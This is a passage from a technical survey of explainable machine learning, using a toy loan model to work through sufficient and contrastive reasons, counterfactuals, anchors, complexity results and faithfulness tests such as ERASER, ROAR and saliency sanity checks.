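Her minimal contrastive reasons are {income} and {savings, guarantor}. She would be refused if she lost her income, or if she lost both her savings and her guarantor, but losing only one of those two would change nothing.

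### How each family determines the other

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that you can derive all the sufficient reasons from all the contrastive ones, or the other way round. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every contrastive reason, and vice versa. Mathematicians call these minimal hitting sets.

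In the loan example, a set that meets both {income} and {savings, guarantor} must contain income and at least one of the other two, which gives the two sufficient pairs. In the other direction, income alone meets both {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, while a set without income must contain both savings and guarantor.

The proof starts from the fact that S is sufficient exactly when no change to the remaining features alters the output, which means that the remaining features are not a contrastive reason. If S shares no feature with some contrastive reason, that reason lies among the remaining features, so S is not sufficient. If S shares a feature with every contrastive reason, the remaining features contain none, so S is sufficient. The same argument works with sufficient and contrastive reasons swapped.

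Ignatiev and colleagues derive the result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosis. The applicant's record contradicts the statement that the model refuses her. A minimal sufficient reason is a minimal part of the record that still contradicts the statement. A minimal contrastive reason is a minimal part of the record whose deletion removes the contradiction.

Lists of reasons made by inspection can easily be incomplete. One example in the paper is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts "read" for a short text if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient reason. But this tree has the same form as the loan model, with length in place of income, so {short, known author} is also one. The duality shows that the list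 is incomplete, because if {short, new thread} were the only minimal sufficient reason, changing the thread alone would change the prediction. The tree still predicts "read" after that change because the author is known.

The duality also gives another way to find a smallest sufficient reason, which is to compute contrastive reasons and find their smallest hitting set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this is often faster than searching directly. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states another consequence of the duality, that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive one. The applicant's savings matter by this test, although the gradient with respect to them is zero.

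When a feature can take many values, a reason such as "an income of exactly €41,300" is needlessly narrow. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) allows each feature a set of values, such as all incomes above some level, and shows that the duality still holds.

It can fail under a weaker definition of sufficiency. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) study crashes of a simulated self-driving car. They call a minimal set of obstacles sufficient if it reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, and necessary if removing it from the full scene prevents that crash. In one scene, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were together sufficient, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore did not prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together did.

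Yaacov and colleagues conclude that neither kind of explanation follows from the other. In the loan model, this is also true of a single explanation, since you can't tell from {income, savings} alone that the guarantor matters. With obstacles, even a complete list of one kind may not be enough to work out the other, because a set of obstacles that causes a crash on an otherwise empty track might not cause it when another obstacle makes the car steer differently.

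### The nearest input with a different output

A contrastive reason identifies the features to change but not their new values. A counterfactual explanation supplies the values. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, to help people understand automated decisions, contest them or get a different result in future. In the usual formal version, the counterfactual for x is the closest input that receives another output:

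x* = argmin over x′ of d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

If the distance d counts the changed features, x* changes exactly the features in a smallest contrastive reason. For the loan applicant, x* is (0, 1, 1), the same person without an income.

With numerical features, the choice of distance matters more. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income and savings, in thousands of euros, add up to at least 50. Someone with an income of 30 and savings of 10 is 10 short.

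- If we count changed features, the best answer adds 10 to either one.
- With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, it adds 5 to each, a distance of 7.1 instead of 10.
- With Manhattan distance, which adds up the separate changes, every way of splitting the 10 is equally close.

The nearest answer also depends on the units. If the bank recorded savings in hundreds of euros instead, each change in savings would count as ten times as large, and the nearest Euclidean answer would add 9.9 to income and 0.1 to savings (both in thousands). *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies this as a key difficulty because the scales of different features rarely correspond meaningfully.

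*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods designed for sparsity, which change as few features as possible, from those designed for proximity, which may change many features slightly. Sparsity has two versions. For the loan applicant, a method that returns minimal contrastive reasons would return both {income} and {savings, guarantor}, while one that minimises the number of features changed would return only {income}.

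A close input may also never occur in practice. According to *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019), Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to come from a "possible world" close to the person's own. The paper's method searches for counterfactuals that are likely to occur. If no real applicant without an income has both savings and a guarantor, (0, 1, 1) is implausible. The nearest plausible refusals are then three inputs that each differ from the applicant in two features.

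Benchmarks usually measure these properties separately. *CEL* (2026), a software library for comparing methods, uses four:

| Property | How *CEL* measures it |
|---|---|
| Validity | The share of proposed inputs that really receive the target output |
| Proximity | Euclidean distance, combined with a count of changed features if some are categories |
| Sparsity | The fraction of features changed |
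| Plausibility | The likelihood of the input under a separate model of the data |

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) measures closeness to the data by the average distance to the nearest training records. It also uses an "oracle score", based on whether independently trained classifiers agree that the new input belongs to the target class. A low oracle score doesn't make a counterfactual false, because the claim is about f. Validity tests whether that claim is true, while the other properties help to choose among the many true counterfactuals.

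A single decision can have a great many minimal reasons. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least five of nine conditions, and an applicant meets all nine. She has 126 minimal sufficient reasons, one for each choice of five conditions, and 126 minimal contrastive reasons, since she would have to lose five to be left with four. All the reasons of each kind are the same size, so we can't choose among them by size. We could choose by which changes she could make, but that depends on her circumstances and not on f.

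### Anchors

A single exception is enough to disqualify a sufficient reason. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) allow a few exceptions and measure how common they are. They look for a rule A that the explained input satisfies, and describe it by two numbers:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

Here z comes from a stated distribution of altered inputs. The rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among anchors they prefer the one with the greatest coverage. With fair-coin features, the possible rules for the loan applicant are:

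| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 3/8 | 1 |
| Income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Savings (or guarantor) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income and savings (or income and guarantor) | 1 | 1/4 |
| Savings and guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 1 | 1/8 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the best anchors are the two minimal sufficient reasons. At 0.7, the best anchor would be "income", which covers twice as many people but is wrong about a quarter of them.

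Testing every rule is impossible when there are many features, so the basic algorithm builds a rule one condition at a time. Starting with no conditions, it repeatedly adds the one that gives the highest estimated precision, until the precision exceeds the threshold with high confidence. To run the model fewer times, it samples mainly from the candidates that could still be the best. For the loan applicant, it would add income first and then savings or guarantor.

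Anchors can reveal surprising behaviour. When one model answered questions about a photograph of a dog, the word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog", even when the question was what floor was in the picture. For a model of LendingClub loans, a credit score of at most 649 was enough to predict a bad loan. For a loan with a score between 649 and 699, the anchor also included the loan amount.

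In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, with anchors than with linear explanations. Readers of a linear explanation such as LIME's have to guess which other inputs its weights apply to.

However, an anchor's precision holds only for the distribution of altered inputs. To explain why a network recognised a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the photograph and covered the rest with other pictures, which they concede is quite unrealistic. Koriche and colleagues add that an anchor's length has no limit. The rule can grow until it includes every feature, which makes its precision trivially 1, and the search may miss a much shorter rule that would have worked.

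### Reasons that hold with high probability

Strict sufficient reasons are often too long to be useful. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research that people can handle only four or five interacting conditions at once. They imagine an approved borrower whose strict reason has six conditions, including citizenship and the age of the account. The model might approve 98% of the people who meet just two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%.

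Probabilistic reasons make this exact. A set S is δ-sufficient if

P(f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

and δ-contrastive if, when the other features keep their values and those in S vary at random, the output differs from f(x) with probability at least δ. For the loan applicant, {income} is sufficient with probability 3/4. As contrastive reasons, {income} has probability 1/2 and {savings, guarantor} has 1/4. The contrastive probability of a set is always 1 minus the sufficient probability of the remaining features, so the two kinds are still closely linked.

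But a longer explanation can now be worse. Suppose a different applicant has an income and a guarantor but no savings. The probability of approval is 3/4 given only her income, and it falls to 1/2 when the explanation also includes her lack of savings.

This means that starting with all the features and dropping one at a time while the probability stays above δ may not find a minimal reason. The procedure can stop at a set where dropping any single feature lowers the probability too far, even though dropping several together would not.

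A set of features also can't express a trade-off. Koriche and colleagues propose linear explanations that can. Such an explanation must match the model at the explained input x, and it covers every input with the same weighted sum as x. Suppose "yes" and an approval are coded as +1, and "no" and a refusal as −1. The weights are 1 for an income and 1/2 each for savings and a guarantor. Someone with an income and savings but no guarantor then gets 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1, which matches the approval. The only other input with this sum is a person with an income and a guarantor but no savings, whom the bank also approves. The explanation therefore means "an income and exactly one of the other two", which no set of fixed features could capture.

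Weights can also explain numerical outputs. In another of their examples, a short credit history adds 11 percentage points to a borrower's interest rate and low debt subtracts 3, giving a rate of 8%.

Sufficient reasons and anchors have a further gap, because they leave open what happens when the rule does not apply. Someone without savings may still get a loan thanks to a guarantor. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region A of inputs and a range B of outputs such that inputs in A give outputs in B and inputs outside A do not. They score each pair by its probability of necessity and sufficiency:

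PNS(A, B) = P(f(z) in B | z in A) × P(f(z) not in B | z not in A)

If B is approval and each feature is independently present or absent with probability 1/2, the region "has an income" scores 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The region "has an income and savings" scores 1 × 5/6 = 5/6, because the bank approves one of the six other kinds of applicant. The points system that reproduces the loan model's outputs scores 1.

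Chen and colleagues learn regions with quadratic boundaries from data. On unseen records from four datasets, their regions scored between 0.75 and 0.99 and beat 17 other methods, though the lead on German credit data was small (0.75 against 0.72). The quadratic boundaries may explain part of this success, because they can follow a model more closely than a short rule can. They are also harder to read than a short rule.

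### Which reasons can a computer find quickly?

The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, so the practical value of these definitions depends on whether an algorithm can avoid testing every set. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Problems that are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder, because even checking an answer takes a difficult search.

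In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how much computation these questions take for linear models, decision trees and neural networks with yes-or-no features. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) did the same in *Additive Models Explained* for models that add up a separate function of each feature and compare the sum with a threshold. The table combines their results with results for ensembles from Koriche and colleagues and *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

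| Model | Smallest contrastive reason | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with a threshold | Tractable | Tractable |
| Decision tree | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Additive model, few possible values per feature | Tractable | Tractable |
| Additive model made of smooth curves (splines) | Tractable | Tractable |
| Additive model made of neural networks or boosted trees, continuous features | NP-complete | coNP-hard (also intractable) |
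| Random forest | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Neural network | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model because the features don't interact before the threshold. In the points system, the applicant needs three points, and if all her features are unknown, the worst case is zero. We fix the features that give her the most points first. Income gives her two and savings a third, so {income, savings} is a smallest sufficient reason. The same method works for additive models once the worst value of each component is known. That value is easy to find for a smooth curve or a short list of values, but hard to find for a neural network with a continuous input.

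Decision trees are a standard example of a readable model, yet finding their smallest sufficient reasons is hard. The duality between sufficient and contrastive reasons helps explain why. Each leaf with a different label gives a set of changes that would lead to it, so a computer can quickly list all the minimal contrastive reasons, as *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows. But a smallest sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each of them, and finding such a smallest hitting set is hard in general. Finding a minimal sufficient reason is tractable, because one can try dropping each feature in turn, leaving it out only if all the leaves still within reach have the same label.

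For a neural network, even checking one proposed sufficient reason is intractable in the worst case (coNP-complete), because the check must rule out every possible exception.

The ranking of models changes with the question. Barceló and colleagues also considered counting how many inputs with certain fixed features receive a positive output, which is needed to compute probabilities. This is tractable for decision trees but as hard for linear models as for neural networks. Deciding whether a feature of an additive model ever affects the decision is also intractable in most of the cases that *Additive Models Explained* covers. All these results describe the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity measures how well people understand a model.

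Allowing exceptions makes explanations shorter but not easier to find. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations*, finding even a minimal δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees, whereas the strict version is tractable. Koriche and colleagues report that getting reliably close to the smallest size is NP-hard for both trees and neural networks. Minimising the relevance error of the linear explanations they propose is also intractable for neural networks, because the search must both choose features and calculate a probability for each choice. When they minimised the fidelity error instead, their exact solver proved within seconds that it had found the best answer on small and medium problems, but not on the largest.

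### Why global reasons are easier

*Unifying Formal Explanations* treats local and global, strict and probabilistic, and sufficient and contrastive reasons as one problem, which is to find a small set S whose value v(S) is at least δ. For global sufficient reasons, the value is an average over all inputs x:

v(S) = E over x of [ P(f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S) ]

In the loan model with fair-coin features, this is the probability that two random applicants who agree on the features in S get the same decision. It is 0.53 when S is empty, 0.81 when S contains only income, 0.88 when it contains income and savings, and 1 when it contains all three features.

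Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when S grows. Learning that one applicant has no savings can make her approval harder to predict, but the gain for people who do have savings outweighs this. Dropping features one at a time therefore always ends at a minimal global reason, though it doesn't always end at a minimal local one.

If the features are independent, the global value is also supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. For example, savings add 1/32 to the empty set, 1/16 to income, and 1/8 to income and guarantor. Global contrastive values are submodular, so a feature adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Local values have neither property.

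These properties lead to several results:

- For decision trees with independent features, a computer can find a minimal global sufficient reason in polynomial time. The local version is NP-hard.
- If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, the same is true of global sufficient and contrastive reasons for any model that runs in polynomial time. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the local versions remain NP-hard.
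- For a smallest global contrastive reason, a greedy algorithm comes within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records, if the features are independent. Sufficient reasons have a weaker guarantee. For local reasons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

These gains are substantial, but a global reason does not explain an individual decision. Two applicants with the same income status usually get the same decision, but that does not explain why the bank approved this applicant. Strict global reasons are also not very informative, because the only minimal one contains every feature that ever affects the output, which in the loan model means all three.

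With a fixed dataset, an exact income that occurs in only one record appears to determine the output by itself, a drawback that conditional Shapley values share. The approximation guarantees also assume that features are independent, which they seldom are in real records.

### What the guarantees cover in practice

A strict reason is a guarantee about every input that counts as possible, so excluding unrealistic inputs can change it. Suppose again that everyone with both savings and a guarantor has an income, and leave the row that contradicts this out of the table. {savings, guarantor} is then sufficient too, because it guarantees an income. Changing only the applicant's income no longer gives a permitted input, so the three possible pairs of features are both the minimal contrastive reasons and the minimal sufficient reasons. The duality still holds, but income is no longer in every sufficient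 reason. As with Shapley values, which table to use depends on whether the question is only about real applicants.

For image classifiers, researchers usually restrict the possible inputs to slightly changed versions of the original image. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) let each pixel change by at most ε and use a verifier, a program that tries to prove statements about a network. The standard method starts with every pixel in the explanation and goes through them one by one. It removes a pixel if the verifier proves that no permitted change to that pixel and those already removed can alter the prediction. Otherwise the pixel stays.

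The result depends on the order in which the inputs are tested. In the loan model, testing savings first would leave {income, guarantor}, and testing the guarantor first would leave {income, savings}.

On a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units, the standard method took about four hours per handwritten digit and seven hours per colour photograph, averaged over three images of each kind. For the digits, an average of 452 of the 784 pixels stayed in the explanation, in every case because the verifier failed to reach an answer and not because it found a change that altered the prediction.

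De Palma and colleagues therefore report undecided pixels separately and let them vary in later tests. The procedure took about 74 minutes per digit and identified, on average, 207 pixels for which the verifier found a change that altered the prediction. The guarantee for the cleared pixels covers only changes of up to ε, so larger changes could still alter the prediction.

Another approach is to use networks that are easier to verify. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies models that add up the outputs of small networks, each of which takes one feature as input. The verifier can check each small network separately, and the number of queries needed to find a smallest sufficient reason grows logarithmically instead of exponentially. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) allows components that combine several features. This makes finding a smallest sufficient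 reason Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, but the number of queries grows only linearly if the interactions have a suitable structure.

Both papers acknowledge that verifiers still cannot handle state-of-the-art networks. Anchors and other sampling methods remain usable on those networks, but their guarantees are statistical and hold only for the distribution the samples came from.

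## How can an explanation be tested against the model?

An explanation is faithful if its claims about the model agree with how the model behaves, so testing one requires working out what it claims. This is easy for a counterfactual, and a single run of the model is enough to check it. One exception would refute a sufficient reason, but confirming one may take a great many runs if there are many features.

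Testing the claim "her income was the most important feature" in this way requires a definition of importance. With a stated baseline and value function, a Shapley value is either calculated correctly or not, so comparing estimates with an exact calculation on a small model shows, for example, whether KernelSHAP used enough samples. Other methods lack such a standard. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) points out that the paper introducing LIME never defines which features are correct to highlight. The algorithm then serves as the definition of importance, so no result could show it to be wrong.

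Researchers therefore usually test attributions from the outside. They remove the features that a method ranks highly and see what happens to the output.

### Tests that remove features

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two such tests for models that classify text. A rationale R is the set of words that an explanation offers as the reason for an output. If f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text x, the two scores are:

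comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence falls when the rationale is missing. Low sufficiency means that the rationale alone produces nearly the same confidence as the full text. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.) If removing a feature from the loan applicant's record means setting it to 0, the scores are:

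| Rationale | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Output from it alone | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Savings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Income and savings | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Savings and guarantor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Income alone has the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. Both scores are correct, because she needs an income but income alone is not enough. Income and savings together get the best score on both tests.

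So does her entire record, which explains nothing, so the tests are only useful with some limit on the length of a rationale. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues keep as many top-scoring words as human annotators marked on average in the same dataset. Alternatively, they average over several lengths:

average comprehensiveness = (1/6) Σ_k [f(x) − f(x without R_k)], with k running from 0 to 5

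Here R₀ is empty, and R₁ to R₅ contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

In the loan model, an explanation is a contrastive reason exactly when its comprehensiveness is 1, and a sufficient reason exactly when its sufficiency is 0. This is because no feature ever counts against an applicant, so no value is worse for the applicant than 0. In other models, testing only one replacement value can miss another that would have changed the output.

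For images, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, follow the output while the picture gradually disappears. Their deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Remove them a few at a time, highest scores first.
3. Plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed.
4. Measure the area under this curve. A small area means that the probability fell quickly, which counts as a good explanation.

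The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. In the deletion test for the loan applicant, a ranking that starts with income gives the outputs 1, 0, 0, 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 1/6. The ranking savings, guarantor, income gives 1, 1, 0, 0 and an area of 1/2. The insertion areas are 1/2 and 1/6 respectively, so the ranking that starts with income does better on both tests. An earlier version of the deletion test, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), also removes regions in the reverse order and measures the area between the two curves.

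### Infidelity

The removal tests use attributions only to rank or select features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers themselves. They draw a random change I, subtract it from the input, use the attribution φ to predict how far the output will fall, and compare this with the real fall:

infidelity(φ) = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

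I·φ is the sum of each feature's score times the size of its change. For the loan applicant, if the changes set features to 0, I·φ is the sum of the removed features' scores. On this test, a lower result is better, and 0 is perfect.

| Changes to the applicant's record | Gradient (1, 0, 0) | Shapley values (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all three features | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one feature, chosen at random | 0 | 1/18 |
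| Remove one or two features, all six choices equally likely | 1/6 | 1/9 |

The gradient perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. The Shapley values do better when two features can be removed at once, because the gradient wrongly predicts that removing both savings and guarantor would have no effect.

Yeh and colleagues prove general results of this kind. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If they remove one feature at a time, occlusion does best. It scores each feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is missing. If they remove sets of features with the weights from Shapley's theory, Shapley values do best. If the only change is a jump to the baseline, every attribution whose scores add up to the total difference in output has zero infidelity. (Some of these results require first multiplying or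 dividing the scores by the input's values.) Choosing the changes therefore amounts to defining importance. Low infidelity is good evidence that the scores predict the effects of those changes, but it can't show that they were the right changes to test.

The same paper defines max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max over y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

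We have reason to suspect an explanation that changes a lot between nearly identical inputs. But max-sensitivity measures only how stable an explanation is, not whether it matches the model. As Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation that gives every input the same scores has a perfect max-sensitivity of 0. A model may also really behave differently at two neighbouring inputs, and a faithful explanation must then change too.

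### What removal does to the input

Like permutation importance, the removal tests can run the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, and whatever replaces a removed pixel can itself affect the output. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might take an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon, so they begin the insertion test with a blurred copy of the image. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it begins at the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion from a black canvas begins far from it.

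Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how badly a test of explanations can go wrong. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, only a rationale, or what remained after the rationale was removed. They then put an ordinary text classifier inside a wrapper that passed complete texts to it unchanged. The wrapper gave the predicted class full confidence when it detected a rationale alone and zero confidence when it detected a remainder.

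The wrapper left predictions and explanations for ordinary texts unchanged. But on movie reviews, it raised the average comprehensiveness of explanations from attention weights (numbers in the network that determine how much it draws on each word) from 0.18 to 0.89. For rationales made of randomly chosen words, the average rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Without the wrapper, the best method, LIME, reached only 0.38.

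These scores were accurate in that the wrapped model's output did collapse when the rationale was missing. But they measured its behavior on texts with words removed, which is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how a model judges reviews. An ordinary classifier has no wrapper, but its training did not determine how it should treat half a review either. When its confidence falls, the missing words may have mattered, or the text may just have been unlike the training data.

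### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these two causes by letting a model get used to the damage. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
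3. Train a new model from scratch on the damaged training images. Repeat this five times to average out chance.
4. Measure the new models' accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method.

A standard network correctly classified 76.68% of the undamaged images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the network's lack of training on such images rather than from the loss of information.

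An experiment on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, confirmed this. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first, and removed in that order. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until all the useless features were gone.

In the image experiments, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of many noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

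Retraining produces a different function, which may not depend on the same inputs as the original model. Suppose again that a bank's model uses only the income entry, and that the applicants with an income are exactly those with a job. If we remove the income entry and retrain, the new model can use the job entry instead and be just as accurate. Income would seem not to matter by this test, even though the original model used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues concede that they evaluate a different model and that redundant features can hide each other's importance, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model.

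According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), retraining can also introduce new clues, because the new model can use the positions of the missing pixels. For instance, if an attribution method always marks the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new model can use to identify the bird.

Even a large fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps without using the model, the image or the label. Such blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases.

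The reason seems to be the shape of the holes, since a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a missing block. On photographs of birds, a network retrained with a random half of the pixels removed was 71% accurate, while one retrained with a single random rectangle of the same area removed was 28% accurate. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may come from the shape of their maps.

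Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example. Two coins are tossed, and the label is the result of the first. Half of the models rely on the second coin. One attribution method correctly identifies which coin each model relies on, while another always identifies the first coin. The second method gets the better ROAR score, because removing the first coin always destroys the information about the label. ROAR thus measures how much information the removed features contain about the label, which is a property of the data. The score reflects the model only to the extent that the model uses that information.

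### Replacing the model

Another way to test an explanation is to keep the input fixed and change the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heatmap cannot explain a model if it stays the same when the model changes completely. They applied two checks to methods that produce heatmaps.

For the parameter check, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random values layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. For the label check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so it has not learned the real relation between images and labels.

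The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed under both checks. Grad-CAM scores each region of an image by how much the last convolutional layer's activity there affects the class score. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the parameters were randomized. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a trained model.

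Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input pass the randomization test only if the signs of their scores are counted. The bird in the input image remained visible in their maps even after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost at once.

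The check is sound for a method that never responds to the model, but a single unchanged explanation proves less, because different models can have the same correct explanation at a given input. For example, the loan model and the rule "approve anyone with an income" are different functions, but both have the gradient (1, 0, 0) at the applicant's input. So the check needs a case in which the correct explanation is known to change.

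In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the original experiments did not ensure this. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a reasonable map for almost any network will highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld built images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. They also put pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. In these tests, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave a clearly different map for an untrained network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so the check no longer distinguishes between them as it originally did.

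Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems, which matter when people use the check to rank methods:

- **Noise gets excellent scores.** The check looks for low similarity between two maps, and two maps of random noise have almost none. A method with noisy maps, such as the plain gradient, therefore has an advantage that has nothing to do with its response to the model.
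- **A partly random network is still partly the same network.** If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, no set of random layers on top can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both times. In networks with connections that skip layers, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were strongly correlated, so a faithful explanation should not change much.

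Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on the parameter check, but they clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that covered parts of the image with a blurred copy. That test has the weaknesses of all removal tests, so it does not prove that the check ranked the methods wrongly. Still, a method that comes last in one test and near the top in another should be examined more closely before it is discarded. The checks are most useful for exposing methods that ignore the model altogether.

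### Benchmarks with a planted answer

A more direct approach is to create a case in which the correct explanation is known in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of correct explanation. The first consists of the features that determine the label in the data. The second consists of the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. Artificial data also make the second kind easier to establish, because their designer can remove a feature without creating an unnatural input.

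*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses pictures of filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the shape, so a heatmap that highlights the background is wrong, provided the network has learned the task. This reasoning would fail for photographs, because a network might well recognise a bird partly by the sky behind it.

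For tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains a network on 4,000 generated examples with 20 features each. Only the first few features affect which of three classes an example belongs to. The paper computes the correct attribution from the formula that generated the labels.

These benchmarks can expose serious mistakes, such as high scores for pure noise. Hooker and colleagues used one to show that removal without retraining can give a good score to the worst possible ranking, and Yona and Greenfeld used theirs to defend guided backpropagation against earlier criticism. But a good result only partly validates a method, for three reasons.

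The trained network may not follow the planted rule. In *AGOP-IxG*'s simplest task, the network was right 92.1% of the time, so its function differed from the planted one. An attribution that faithfully reflected this difference would score lower. A network might also recognise a triangle by one corner, and a map of that corner would then be more faithful than a map of the entire triangle. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by using hand-built models whose behaviour is known exactly.

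The correct attribution also depends on how attribution is defined, even when the function is known. In the loan model, for instance, income's correct share depends on the baseline. Anyone who plants an answer therefore has to choose a definition, and the choice favours some methods. In *AGOP-IxG*'s linear task, the correct score is a feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so the exact gradient would count as wrong. In its nonlinear task, the correct score is the input multiplied by the gradient of the true formula, which closely resembles the method the paper proposes. A planted sufficient reason or counterfactual would not need such a choice, because its definition is already complete.

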